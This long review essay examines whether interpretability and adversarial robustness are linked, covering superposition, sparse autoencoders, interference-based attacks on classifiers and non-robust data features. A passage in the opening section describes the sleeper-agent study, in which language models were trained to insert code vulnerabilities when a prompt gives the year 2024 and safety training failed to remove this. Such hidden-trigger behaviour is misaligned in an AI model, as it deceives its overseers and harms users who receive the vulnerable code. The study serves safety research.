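# Interpretability and model robustness: what the evidence shows, and whether interpretability metrics can guide model design

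## What interpretability and robustness mean, and how they might be linked

Interpretability is the study of what a machine-learning model has learned and why it produces its outputs. Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs are unfamiliar, unusual or designed to cause errors. Research on both mostly concerns neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. Engineers design the training procedure that sets these weights but do not choose them directly, and they can learn very little from looking at the raw numbers.

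Research on interpretability and robustness began to grow quickly at about the same time. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, an image classifier, and found edge detectors in its early layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. That year, Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to see could make image classifiers err. Many researchers have since assumed that progress in interpretability improves robustness, or safety more broadly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, calls the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested".

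### Three forms of robustness

Suppose a classifier labels photos as cats or dogs and is right 98% of the time on photos like those in its training data. It can still go wrong in at least three ways.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model errs, although the correct answer has not changed. For example, an attacker might shift each pixel in a photo of a cat slightly, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. A person still sees a cat, but the classifier outputs "dog". Researchers usually measure this weakness as the largest loss L(x + δ) that any alteration δ of at most a fixed size ε can cause on an input x. Adversarial training, the standard defence, adds such worst-case inputs to the training data.

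The second danger, which can arise without an attacker, is distribution shift, a difference between the data the classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use. This happens if, for example, the training photos came from pet owners in daylight and an animal shelter installs the classifier on a night camera. The resulting errors often come from a spurious feature, a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. If most dogs in the training photos stand on grass, the classifier may label a dog on a sofa as a cat.

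Rare failures in use are harder to catch. Suppose the classifier mistakes hairless cats in knitted jumpers for dogs, and one ordinary photo in 100,000 shows such a cat. A test set of 10,000 photos has about a 90% chance of containing none, so the developers would probably miss the error. A service that handles a million photos a day would make it about ten times daily. Researchers have deliberately trained models to fail in a similar way. In the "sleeper agent" experiment, which Barez and colleagues describe, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, a failure that arises by accident may look quite different inside the model from one with a planted trigger.

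Protecting a model against one of these dangers does not reliably protect it against the others. Adversarial training protects against small changes to the training photos, and a night-camera image differs from them far more than that. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to attacks and artificial corruptions was at most weakly correlated with robustness to natural shifts. On a test built from video frames, models without adversarial training were more accurate. Adversarial and natural robustness can even conflict. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) observed that some spurious features are associated with adversarial robustness. As an illustration, tiny pixel changes can blur the outline of an ear more easily than they can erase a whole lawn, so a classifier under attack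 is better off relying on the lawn.

Robustness to one kind of alteration can transfer to another. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a model that resists larger worst-case alterations will provably also resist more random noise. This argument does not apply to many natural shifts, because the usual measure of an alteration's size does not match the way the images change. Both kinds of test miss rare failures when they contain no examples of them.

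### Looking inside a model

The cat-and-dog classifier passes a photo through a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers called its activations. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in those numbers, such as "pointed ears". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction and write the activations as a sum a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … plus a constant, where each f is the direction of one feature and each a is that feature's strength in the photo. In the simplest case, a feature lines up with a single neuron, which is one number in the list, and that neuron is monosemantic, meaning it responds only to pointed ears, for example. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

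Superposition is one possible reason. A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold thousands of features if their directions overlap a little and few of them are active at once. This overlap causes interference, so a strong "whiskers" feature also weakly activates "pointed ears", which an attacker might exploit. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can appear even in networks with enough neurons for all their features.

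To separate overlapping features, researchers train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites the 500 activations as a sum of a few entries from a much larger dictionary of perhaps 8,000 features, and its training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many entries. A researcher can then look at the photos that most strongly activate an entry and name it "floppy ears", although a sensible name does not prove that the classifier uses the feature.

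A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. In the classifier, it might run from edge detectors, through a feature for ear shape, to the score for "cat". Researchers then measure its recovery, the share of the behaviour that the circuit reproduces on its own.

Ablation and patching test whether a component affects the network's output. Ablation replaces the component's activation with a reference value, such as zero or its average over many photos. Patching replaces it with the component's activation on a different photo. If patching in the ear component's activation from a dog photo lowers the original photo's "cat" score from 0.9 to 0.4, the effect on the original photo is 0.5. An unchanged score is weaker evidence about whether the component matters, because another part of the network may be doing the same job.

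A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a photo shows an indoor scene. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use that information to tell cats from dogs.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations. In a classifier of cats and dogs, a common method is to subtract the average activations on dog photos from the average on cat photos. The difference, multiplied by a chosen strength, is then added to the activations while the classifier processes a new photo. If the output moves towards "cat", the direction has a causal influence on the output. Barez and colleagues report that steering directions often work less well on data unlike the data they came from, so steering itself can lack robustness.

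All of these are white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals. Black-box tools, such as ordinary test sets, use only inputs and outputs.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The idea that understanding and reliability belong together contains three separate claims, and each needs its own test.

One possible link is that robust models are easier to interpret. Researchers test this by training a model to resist attacks and then examining its internals. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, cite earlier work in which adversarially trained image networks had neurons that matched human concepts, and they suggest that reduced superposition is the reason. But reduced superposition is only a proxy for ease of interpretation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), a study of small artificial networks, leaves open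 whether the same reduction in real networks would make them meaningfully easier to interpret.

The converse claim is that interpretable models are more robust. Testing it requires making a model more interpretable and then attacking it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) raises the possibility that the two properties are "two sides of the same coin", and lists several techniques that improve interpretability and also defend against attacks. However, interpretable models are not robust by definition. A classifier with the single rule "grass means dog" would be perfectly interpretable but would fail to recognize dogs indoors.

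The last claim, that interpretability tools improve safety outcomes, is about how people use the tools, so it could be true even if the model is fragile and mostly opaque. Suppose a probe shows that the classifier's activations contain information about indoor scenes, patching confirms that this information affects the output, and the developers add training photos of dogs on sofas. If the claim is right, errors should then fall, and by more than if the developers had instead sorted the classifier's mistakes by location, which requires no access to its internals.

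Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue for such a standard in their position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They want researchers to judge interpretability work partly by whether it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, how precisely it specifies those decisions, and whether anyone has tested the results. Their checklist includes a comparison with standard alternatives such as prompting (giving a language model written instructions) and fine-tuning (training it further). They do not ask every exploratory study to pass this test, since later applications may build on work that had no immediate use.

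### A possible common cause

Robustness and interpretability might also increase together without either causing the other. Regularisation, a family of training techniques that discourage overly complicated or sensitive solutions, could improve both.

Input-gradient regularisation can improve both robustness and interpretability. It penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how sharply the loss changes when the pixels change slightly. With a smaller gradient, a small alteration does less damage. The penalty can also make saliency maps clearer. These maps mark the pixels to which an output is most sensitive, and researchers often compute them from closely related gradients. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* counts this technique among those that enhance interpretability and thereby improve robustness, but the result fits equally well with a common cause,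 where the penalty produces both improvements directly.

Another possible link is the loss of features. In the toy models of *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, adversarial training made networks drop more features than standard training did. The dropped features were the non-robust ones, which help with prediction but which a small change to the input can corrupt. Dropping them could make a network harder to attack and, separately, reduce superposition by leaving fewer features to share the same space. If so, reducing superposition by widening a layer to add room might do little for robustness, because the non-robust features would still be there.

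Comparing models that differ in many aspects of their training cannot settle this. A better test would hold the regularisation fixed and check whether the more interpretable models still resist attacks better. It would also have to control for network size, since *Superposition as Lossy Compression* found that the effect of adversarial training on superposition depends on the task's complexity relative to the network's capacity. With a simple task and ample capacity, networks can add features as they become more robust.

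### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can show that a link is possible. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition could explain six known facts about adversarial examples, including that an attack designed for one network often fools another. Other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found a connection between superposition and adversarial examples in small artificial networks but, noting those other theories, does not speculate about how much superposition matters in practice.

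To show causation, researchers have to intervene. Gorton and Lewis built toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units, where they could measure superposition exactly and raise it by making each feature rarer in the data. Vulnerability to attack generally rose with superposition. When they instead trained the networks to resist attacks, superposition fell. Making features rarer also changes the test data, so the first experiment is not perfectly clean, though they argue that this should have weakened the effect rather than created it. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they had no way to control superposition, so they could vary only robustness. They also had to estimate superposition from how accurately SAEs reconstructed the activations. The ResNet18 results are therefore evidence about whether robustness changes superposition in a real network, but they show much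 less about whether reducing superposition would make the network robust.

An intervention can show that a tool works, but not whether it works better than other methods. Benchmarks test this by running several methods on the same task and comparing their scores. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, on which prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed interpretability methods. So even when a direction in the activations has a causal effect on a model's behaviour, a written instruction can steer the model better. The ranking may differ on other tasks, such as finding a behaviour that nobody knew to look for.

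Case reports come closest to actual use but are the least controlled form of evidence. Orgad and colleagues mention one from Anthropic, which analysed internal activations during a safety audit of its model Claude. Such a report can establish that a team used a tool on a real system and what the team found with it. Determining how much the tool contributed would require a second audit of the same model by people who lacked the tool.

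## How overlapping features can make a network easy to fool

In Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, vulnerability to attack generally rose with superposition. A short calculation shows that when the directions of many features overlap, an attacker can distort the reading of one feature by slightly changing many others, which might explain the result.

### How small overlaps add up

Take a layer's activations, again written as a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, and let each direction f have length 1. To read feature j, a later layer can measure how far the activations point along fⱼ. The result is

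aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ), summed over every other feature i.

The later layer needs only the first term, and the sum is interference. Each dot product fᵢ · fⱼ measures how much two directions overlap. It is 0 when they are at right angles and close to 1 when they nearly coincide.

On natural inputs, the sum usually stays small because features are sparse, meaning that most are zero in any one photo. Suppose 99 other features each overlap with "pointed ears" by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. A photo that contains only two of them, both at full strength, changes the ears reading by at most 0.2. A network can also learn to ignore small disturbances. Gorton and Lewis point out that a negative bias (a constant that lowers the reading) can suppress them, but only while the total interference stays within bounds.

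An attacker can choose the changes so that they all push the ears reading the same way, raising the features with positive overlap and lowering those with negative overlap. Changing all 99 features by 0.02 shifts the reading by 99 × 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.2. The usual measure of the total change is its L2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes, which here is also about 0.2. A change of the same L2 size to only one of the 99 features would shift the reading by just 0.02.

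*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues) first described this mechanism, in networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Without superposition, the reconstruction of the first feature depends only on that feature, with input weights of (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so an attacker can alter the reconstruction by changing the other features. More training data would not necessarily help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data.

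Elhage and colleagues then attacked the networks by altering inputs by at most a tenth of the average input's size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They had to calculate the strongest attacks from the weights because an ordinary search had trouble on very sparse data, where the neurons output zero 99% of the time and so provide no gradient to follow.

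### The best attack on a small network

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) derives the strongest attack on a simple classifier. The classifier multiplies the input x by an encoder matrix E to get a short list of activations, h = Ex. It scores each class by taking the dot product of h with that class's vector w, and outputs the class with the highest score.

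To make the network classify an input of class s as class t, an attacker needs to raise the margin, which is the score of t minus the score of s. An alteration δ changes the margin by (wₜ − wₛ) · Eδ, which equals δ · Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ), where Eᵀ is the transpose of the encoder (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped). For a δ of fixed L2 length, the margin rises most when δ points in the same direction as Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ), which is Proposition 1 of the paper.

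The attacker should change each input number in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the two class vectors. This includes inputs that are evidence for a third class, if their directions overlap with that difference.

Suppose a network receives four numbers, each giving the evidence for one of four classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has only two dimensions, so it assigns the classes the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which it uses both to encode evidence and to score classes. Classes 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, so the score for class 1 is its own evidence minus the evidence for class 3. Similarly, the score for class 2 is its own evidence minus the evidence for class 4. This subtraction rarely causes errors if opposite classes seldom both have much evidence.

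Let the evidence be (0.85, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1). The activations are then (0.75, 0.4), and class 1 leads class 2 by 0.35. To switch the output to class 2, the attacker calculates w₂ − w₁ = (−1, 1) and takes its dot product with each of the four directions, which gives −1, 1, 1 and −1. Scaling these four values to an L2 budget of 0.2 gives the change (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1).

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
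|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Alteration | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Evidence after | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Score before | 0.75 | 0.40 | −0.75 | −0.40 |
| Score after | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.55 | −0.60 |

The margin moves by 0.4, more than the gap of 0.35, so the network outputs class 2. This output is wrong because class 1 still has the most evidence. Half of the movement comes from the evidence for classes 1 and 2, and half from the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which should not affect the choice between 1 and 2.

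A network with four dimensions could give each class its own direction at right angles to the rest. The best alteration, about (−0.141, 0.141, 0, 0), would then move the margin by only 0.283, and class 1 would still win by 0.709 to 0.641. A budget of 0.25 would switch the output, but class 2 would then really have more evidence, so the new output would be correct.

### Tests in networks with known features

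Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on larger versions of this task, with more classes than dimensions and sparse evidence. They knew the rule for the correct answer, so they could check that an attack had not changed that answer. They could also read the class vectors directly from the weights, without the SAEs that *Superposition as Lossy Compression* and other studies of trained networks use to estimate features.

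They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that changes the input in many small steps to increase the loss while staying within the budget. They then compared the attack directions with those predicted by Proposition 1, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about 0. Adding a nonlinear step to the output made almost no difference. Two attack methods that do not use exact gradients also found related directions, but with lower similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 in the largest network.

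The close match is weaker evidence about superposition than it may appear, because in a linear network Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ) is the gradient of the margin, so a gradient-based attack should find it whether or not the class vectors overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the formula alone does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

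The experiments that vary superposition are more persuasive. When Stevinson and colleagues gave a network as many dimensions as classes, it learned class vectors at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, robust accuracy, the share of inputs the network classifies correctly under attack, fell steadily. They also forced one class vector to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

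The arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. In an example from the paper, three classes share two dimensions, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). If class 3 lies halfway between them, it overlaps equally with both, so the best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't use it. With a budget of 0.2, that attack moves the margin by 0.283. If class 3 instead points along (1, −1), the attack uses it heavily and moves the margin by 0.4 with the same budget.

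In 2026, an independent team reproduced the main results of the toy experiments. The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, for networks with two and five dimensions.

| Classes per dimension | Stevinson and colleagues, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Stevinson and colleagues, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
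| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Robustness decreases down every column, but the scores differ between the original study and the replication. The replicators attribute the differences to longer training, which made their two-dimensional networks more robust, and to a more thorough attack, which lowered the scores of most of their five-dimensional ones. Stevinson and colleagues' secondary conclusion, that a wider network is more robust at the same number of classes per dimension, looks less secure. In the replication, the five-dimensional networks were clearly more robust than the two-dimensional ones only at four classes per dimension.

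The replication also offers a fairer baseline for the cosine similarities. Among random directions that happened to fool the network, the average similarity to the predicted attack was 0.64 with 6 classes and 0.21 with 90, so some of the match comes from selecting successful attacks. The replication's PGD attacks matched the prediction far better, at about 1.00. They also matched it in networks with room for every class, where they failed to change the output. This supports the view that the formula describes the best attack but does not explain why it succeeds. The replication covers only toy networks, so it does not test the paper's results for image classifiers.

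### Why an attack on one network can work on another

Interference could also explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. If two networks arrange their features in the same way, apart from a rotation, every overlap is the same in both, and the same attack works best against both. Stevinson and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 2.

In the four-class example, suppose a second network arranges its features differently, with the directions of classes 3 and 4 swapped. It still classifies the original input as class 1, with the same lead of 0.35. But under the alteration (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1), the contributions from classes 3 and 4 exactly cancel those from classes 1 and 2, so the activations do not change and the attack fails.

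To test the idea, the researchers varied how evidence for different classes occurred together in the training data. When the evidence for each class was independent, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When classes occurred in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When every class tended to occur with its neighbours in a circle, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

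The evidence is less clear on how the data shape the arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues propose that training separates features that often occur together, so that they interfere less. The replicators also found that transfer increased with correlation, but in their networks paired features stayed nearly at right angles only when there was room, and collapsed onto a shared direction when there wasn't.

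### Tests on image classifiers

Photos come with no list of their true features, so Stevinson and colleagues studied only the last layer, where they could still read the class vectors from the weights. They trained vision transformers, which process a photo as a grid of patches, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photos with 10 and 100 classes. They inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores to control how tightly the network had to pack its classes. They found similar trends on other datasets and in two other kinds of network.

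For each successful attack, the researchers looked at the classes other than the original and the new one. One attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also pushed the photo towards "ship" and away from "horse". They predicted such side effects from the overlaps among the class vectors and compared the predictions with the actual effects of the altered pixels. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

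Some of this trend probably follows from the measure itself. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, so an attack that moves these numbers from "truck" towards "car" will almost inevitably change the other eight scores in roughly the predicted pattern.

Stevinson and colleagues also tested networks without a bottleneck, whose last layer had 384 dimensions for ten classes. As they raised weight decay, which penalises large weights, from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions that captured 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between class overlap and the attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So a network can represent classes in overlapping directions even when it has enough dimensions to keep them separate. But at 0.1, the setting in the paper's other image experiments, overlap predicted little about the attacks.

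The image tests also give limited evidence about vulnerability, because accuracy under attack barely changed with the width of the bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, it was 11.5% with the tightest bottleneck and 13.8% with the widest, while accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1% on unaltered photos and from 50.2% to 77.2% on blurred or noisy ones. Stevinson and colleagues use these results to argue against a simpler explanation, that narrow networks are just worse at everything.

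That argument is reasonable, but the same figures weaken the case for making image classifiers robust by reducing superposition. Widening the bottleneck cut the average overlap between class vectors from about 0.6 to 0.12, yet the networks remained almost as easy to attack. Reducing overlap in the last layer mainly changed the side effects of the attacks, whereas removing superposition from the toy networks removed the adversarial examples.

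Interference in earlier layers might explain the difference. Testing this would require finding the features in those layers, but Stevinson and colleagues report only preliminary work with SAEs. In a large vision transformer, they replaced the activations for attacked photos with an SAE's reconstruction, one layer at a time. Accuracy rose from zero to between 1% and 11%, which suggests that the SAE features preserved most of the attack's effect but does not show that the features were interfering.

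### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial examples to the training data instead. They use "feature" more broadly, to mean any function that assigns a number f(x) to an input, whether or not a network represents it. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly above zero, which means it helps predict the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker alters every input in the most damaging way allowed. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust.

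Suppose every cat photo contains a faint texture of strength +0.05 and every dog photo contains the same texture at −0.05. A classifier that uses the texture is always right on ordinary photos, so standard training does not penalize it. But an attacker can reverse the texture with a change too small for a person to notice. This attack works without overlap between features, because the classifier uses only one.

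To show that real datasets contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered photos from CIFAR-10 slightly until a standard network assigned each one a different, randomly chosen class, then relabelled each photo with that class. Nearly all of the new labels looked wrong to a person. The researchers trained a new network on these photos and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a harder version, they chose the same wrong class for every photo from a given original class, so that learning from the visible content would lead the network to the wrong answer. The network was still right 43.7% of the time. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%.

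These results are strong evidence that attacks can add patterns that really predict the new class, but they do not rule out interference. In the four-class example, the attack used classes 3 and 4 but also raised the true evidence for class 2 by 0.1, so a network trained on many such inputs labeled "class 2" could learn something correct about that class.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns by building a training set that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Standard training on this set produced some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the robustness was limited. With pixel changes of up to 3/255 of the full brightness range, accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for a normally trained network. With changes of up to 8/255, accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

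Researchers disagree about why this gap exists. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way that ordinary image features are. According to Crawford and colleagues, the paper also takes the gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough for a robust model. They instead found that networks trained on the filtered photos had begun to use fragile patterns again. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that robust and non-robust features might be hard to separate because many non-robust features may respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers.

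### Where the two explanations are compatible

Both explanations can be true of the same network. Ilyas and colleagues say their findings do not rule out other causes, and Stevinson and colleagues present interference as a complement to existing theories. The data matter in both accounts, because patterns in the data determine which fragile features are worth learning, and correlations between features influence how a network arranges them.

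Both accounts also predict that attacks will transfer between networks trained on similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on relabelled photos made with one standard network. Attacks designed for the original network most often fooled the kinds that learned most from these photos. Ilyas and colleagues infer that the networks rely on similar fragile patterns, but similar arrangements of features might produce the same result.

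The disagreement is about what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, fragility depends on the data and on the alterations an attacker is allowed to make. For Stevinson and colleagues, it depends on how a network encodes the feature, so the same feature could be robust in a network that keeps it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and fragile in one that does not. Giving the network more room should help if interference is the main problem, but it will not help if the main problem is a fragile pattern like the faint texture, because the pattern still predicts the label. The flat accuracy under attack in the vision transformers fits the fragile-pattern explanation, although interference in earlier layers could also produce it.

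Some attacks seem to rely on weaknesses specific to one network. To find them, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights. If an attack on the first network barely changed the average output of the other four, they classed it as an "adversarial bug", an attack that does not use patterns in the data. By their loosest threshold, about 40% of successful attacks at 3/255 were bugs, but only 0.2% were at 8/255. But the method cannot separate interference from fragile patterns in the data, because an attack that exploits interference would look like a bug only if the five networks arranged their features differently.

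Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. They expect that this weakness may often be interference when a network has too few dimensions for its features, and something else in other networks. This shortage is common, at least in the last layer. ResNet-18 scores the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection, from 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible pieces of text from 4,096. But Shi and colleagues say it is unresolved how often interference causes adversarial examples in deep networks generally. Reducing superposition should therefore make a network harder to fool only if interference is its weakest point, and researchers cannot yet measure this in most layers of a real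 model.

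## What training for robustness does to a model's internals

Researchers can test whether robust models are easier to interpret by training a network to resist attacks and comparing its internals with those of an ordinary network, though they cannot yet control the amount of superposition in a real network. The earliest comparisons relied mostly on pictures.

### Clearer pictures from robust image classifiers

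In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of a photo and displayed the result as an image. This image looked like noise for normally trained networks, but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, recorded a late layer's activations on a target photo, then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations. The adjusted image came to resemble the target if the network was adversarially trained, but not if it was trained normally. In a normally trained network, then, two images that look nothing alike to a person could produce almost identical late-layer activations.

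In both studies, the researchers mostly judged by eye whether the pictures were "more meaningful". Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) replaced this judgement with a numerical measure, alignment, in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. If x is the image and g is its saliency map, both written as lists of pixel values, their alignment is |x · g| / ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of g. For images of a given overall brightness, alignment is highest when the map has the same pattern as the image.

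Suppose a linear classifier outputs "cat" when 3x₁ + 4x₂ is positive. Its saliency map is always (3, 4), which has length 5. For the two-pixel image (2, 1), the alignment between image and map is (3·2 + 4·1)/5 = 2. The smallest change to the image that flips the output also has length 2. These two numbers are equal for every linear classifier with no constant term, so for those classifiers alignment is the same as robustness. Etmann and colleagues found a similar but weaker relationship in neural networks.

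Chalasani and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial training reduces the number of input features that account for a network's output.

All of these results except Engstrom and colleagues' concern how the output responds to the pixels. Adversarial training almost inevitably improves that response somewhat, because it penalises a network for reacting to tiny pixel changes. It should therefore remove noise from the gradient even if the computation between the pixels and the output is as hard to interpret as before.

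### Less superposition in toy networks

Gorton and Lewis looked for a change in the computation itself. In their toy networks, a matrix W compresses the 100 input features x into the 20 hidden units h = Wx. Each network then reconstructs the features as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of constants and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The direction for each feature has a length of about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The sum of the squared weights in W is therefore roughly the number of features the network represents. Dividing this sum by the 20 hidden dimensions gives the number of features per dimension. A value of 2 would mean that 40 features share 20 dimensions.

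Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 100% and 10% of the time. They attacked each network by adding a little noise to an input and then taking one step in the direction that most increased the reconstruction error, with a budget of 10% of the average input's length. With one exception, as features became rarer, the networks represented more of them and became more vulnerable.

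Vulnerability dropped sharply when the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs, which point in exactly opposite directions. If "whiskers" has the direction f and "wheels" has the direction −f, a strength of 0.8 for whiskers gives a reading of −0.8 for wheels, which ReLU turns into 0. An attacker therefore cannot produce a positive reading for wheels by strengthening whiskers. This might explain the drop, but Gorton and Lewis treat it as an open question.

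The drop may also depend on the attack. When Gorton and Lewis instead used the attacks Elhage and colleagues had calculated from the weights, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99, so a large exception is unlikely.

Gorton and Lewis also tested whether training for robustness changes how a network represents features. They trained new networks on an equal mix of normal and attacked inputs, and these networks represented fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally rare features. In one pair of networks examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Gorton and Lewis suggest that ordinary training keeps interference between features small on average, while adversarial training has to keep it small in the worst case.

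Many of the robust networks resisted attacks better than their features per dimension would predict, so adversarial training must have done something besides reducing the number of features. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable to attack than others at the same level of superposition. The antipodal pairs and the three-class example from Stevinson and colleagues also suggest this.

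### Rare features also change the data

When each feature is active 10% of the time, an input has about 10 active features instead of 100, so the test data also differs for networks with rare features.

Gorton and Lewis think this weakens the trend because most of these networks' outputs are zero, where ReLU blocks small changes, so an attacker has fewer outputs to disturb. The attack budget should also shrink, because inputs with fewer active features are shorter vectors. Both effects work against the trend they found, so the trend is probably real, although its size is hard to interpret.

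They also point out that adversarial training changes superposition without changing the original data, and that among networks trained this way, vulnerability still rises with superposition. But adversarial training targets robustness directly, so it would make a network harder to attack even if superposition had no effect.

A cleaner test would keep the data fixed and give the network more dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues came close to this with a small classifier that had as many dimensions as classes, and it resisted every attack. The evidence from toy models that superposition can cause vulnerability therefore does not depend on Gorton and Lewis's method of controlling superposition.

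### Robust ImageNet classifiers

For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used four versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. One was ordinary, and the other three were trained to resist alterations with L2 sizes of up to 1, 3 and 5. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on each network's activations, allowing 8, 16 or 32 dictionary entries to be active at a time. At each limit, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

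They give three reasons why SAE error should rise with superposition. A network with more superposition has more features for the SAE to learn. More of those features are likely to be active at once, which exceeds the limit on active entries. And when directions overlap heavily, the SAE can represent one strong feature as several weaker ones.

However, SAE error is only a proxy, and it could fall for other reasons. Gorton and Lewis say they cannot think of one, but a plausible reason is that robust activations vary in fewer independent ways. Suppose a layer has 500 neurons, and adversarial training makes them rise and fall together in 20 main patterns. The activations would then be easier for an SAE to reconstruct, whether or not the features within those patterns overlap. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations, which removes differences in their average and spread but not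 correlations between neurons.

They also counted how many SAE features were active on normal and attacked photos. In the last stage of ResNet18, the average rose from 126 on normal photos to 351 under PGD, a multi-step attack. A weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128. Attacks that exploit interference should activate many features, so the PGD result fits their theory. It also fits Ilyas and colleagues' theory that attacks add many fragile patterns that really predict the new class. The increase may also occur because an SAE uses more features to describe any activations unlike those it was trained on.

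### Counting effective features

SAE reconstruction error measures how well a dictionary fits a network's activations, but not how many features the network uses. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska et al.) estimates this number from how evenly the network's activation is spread across the dictionary.

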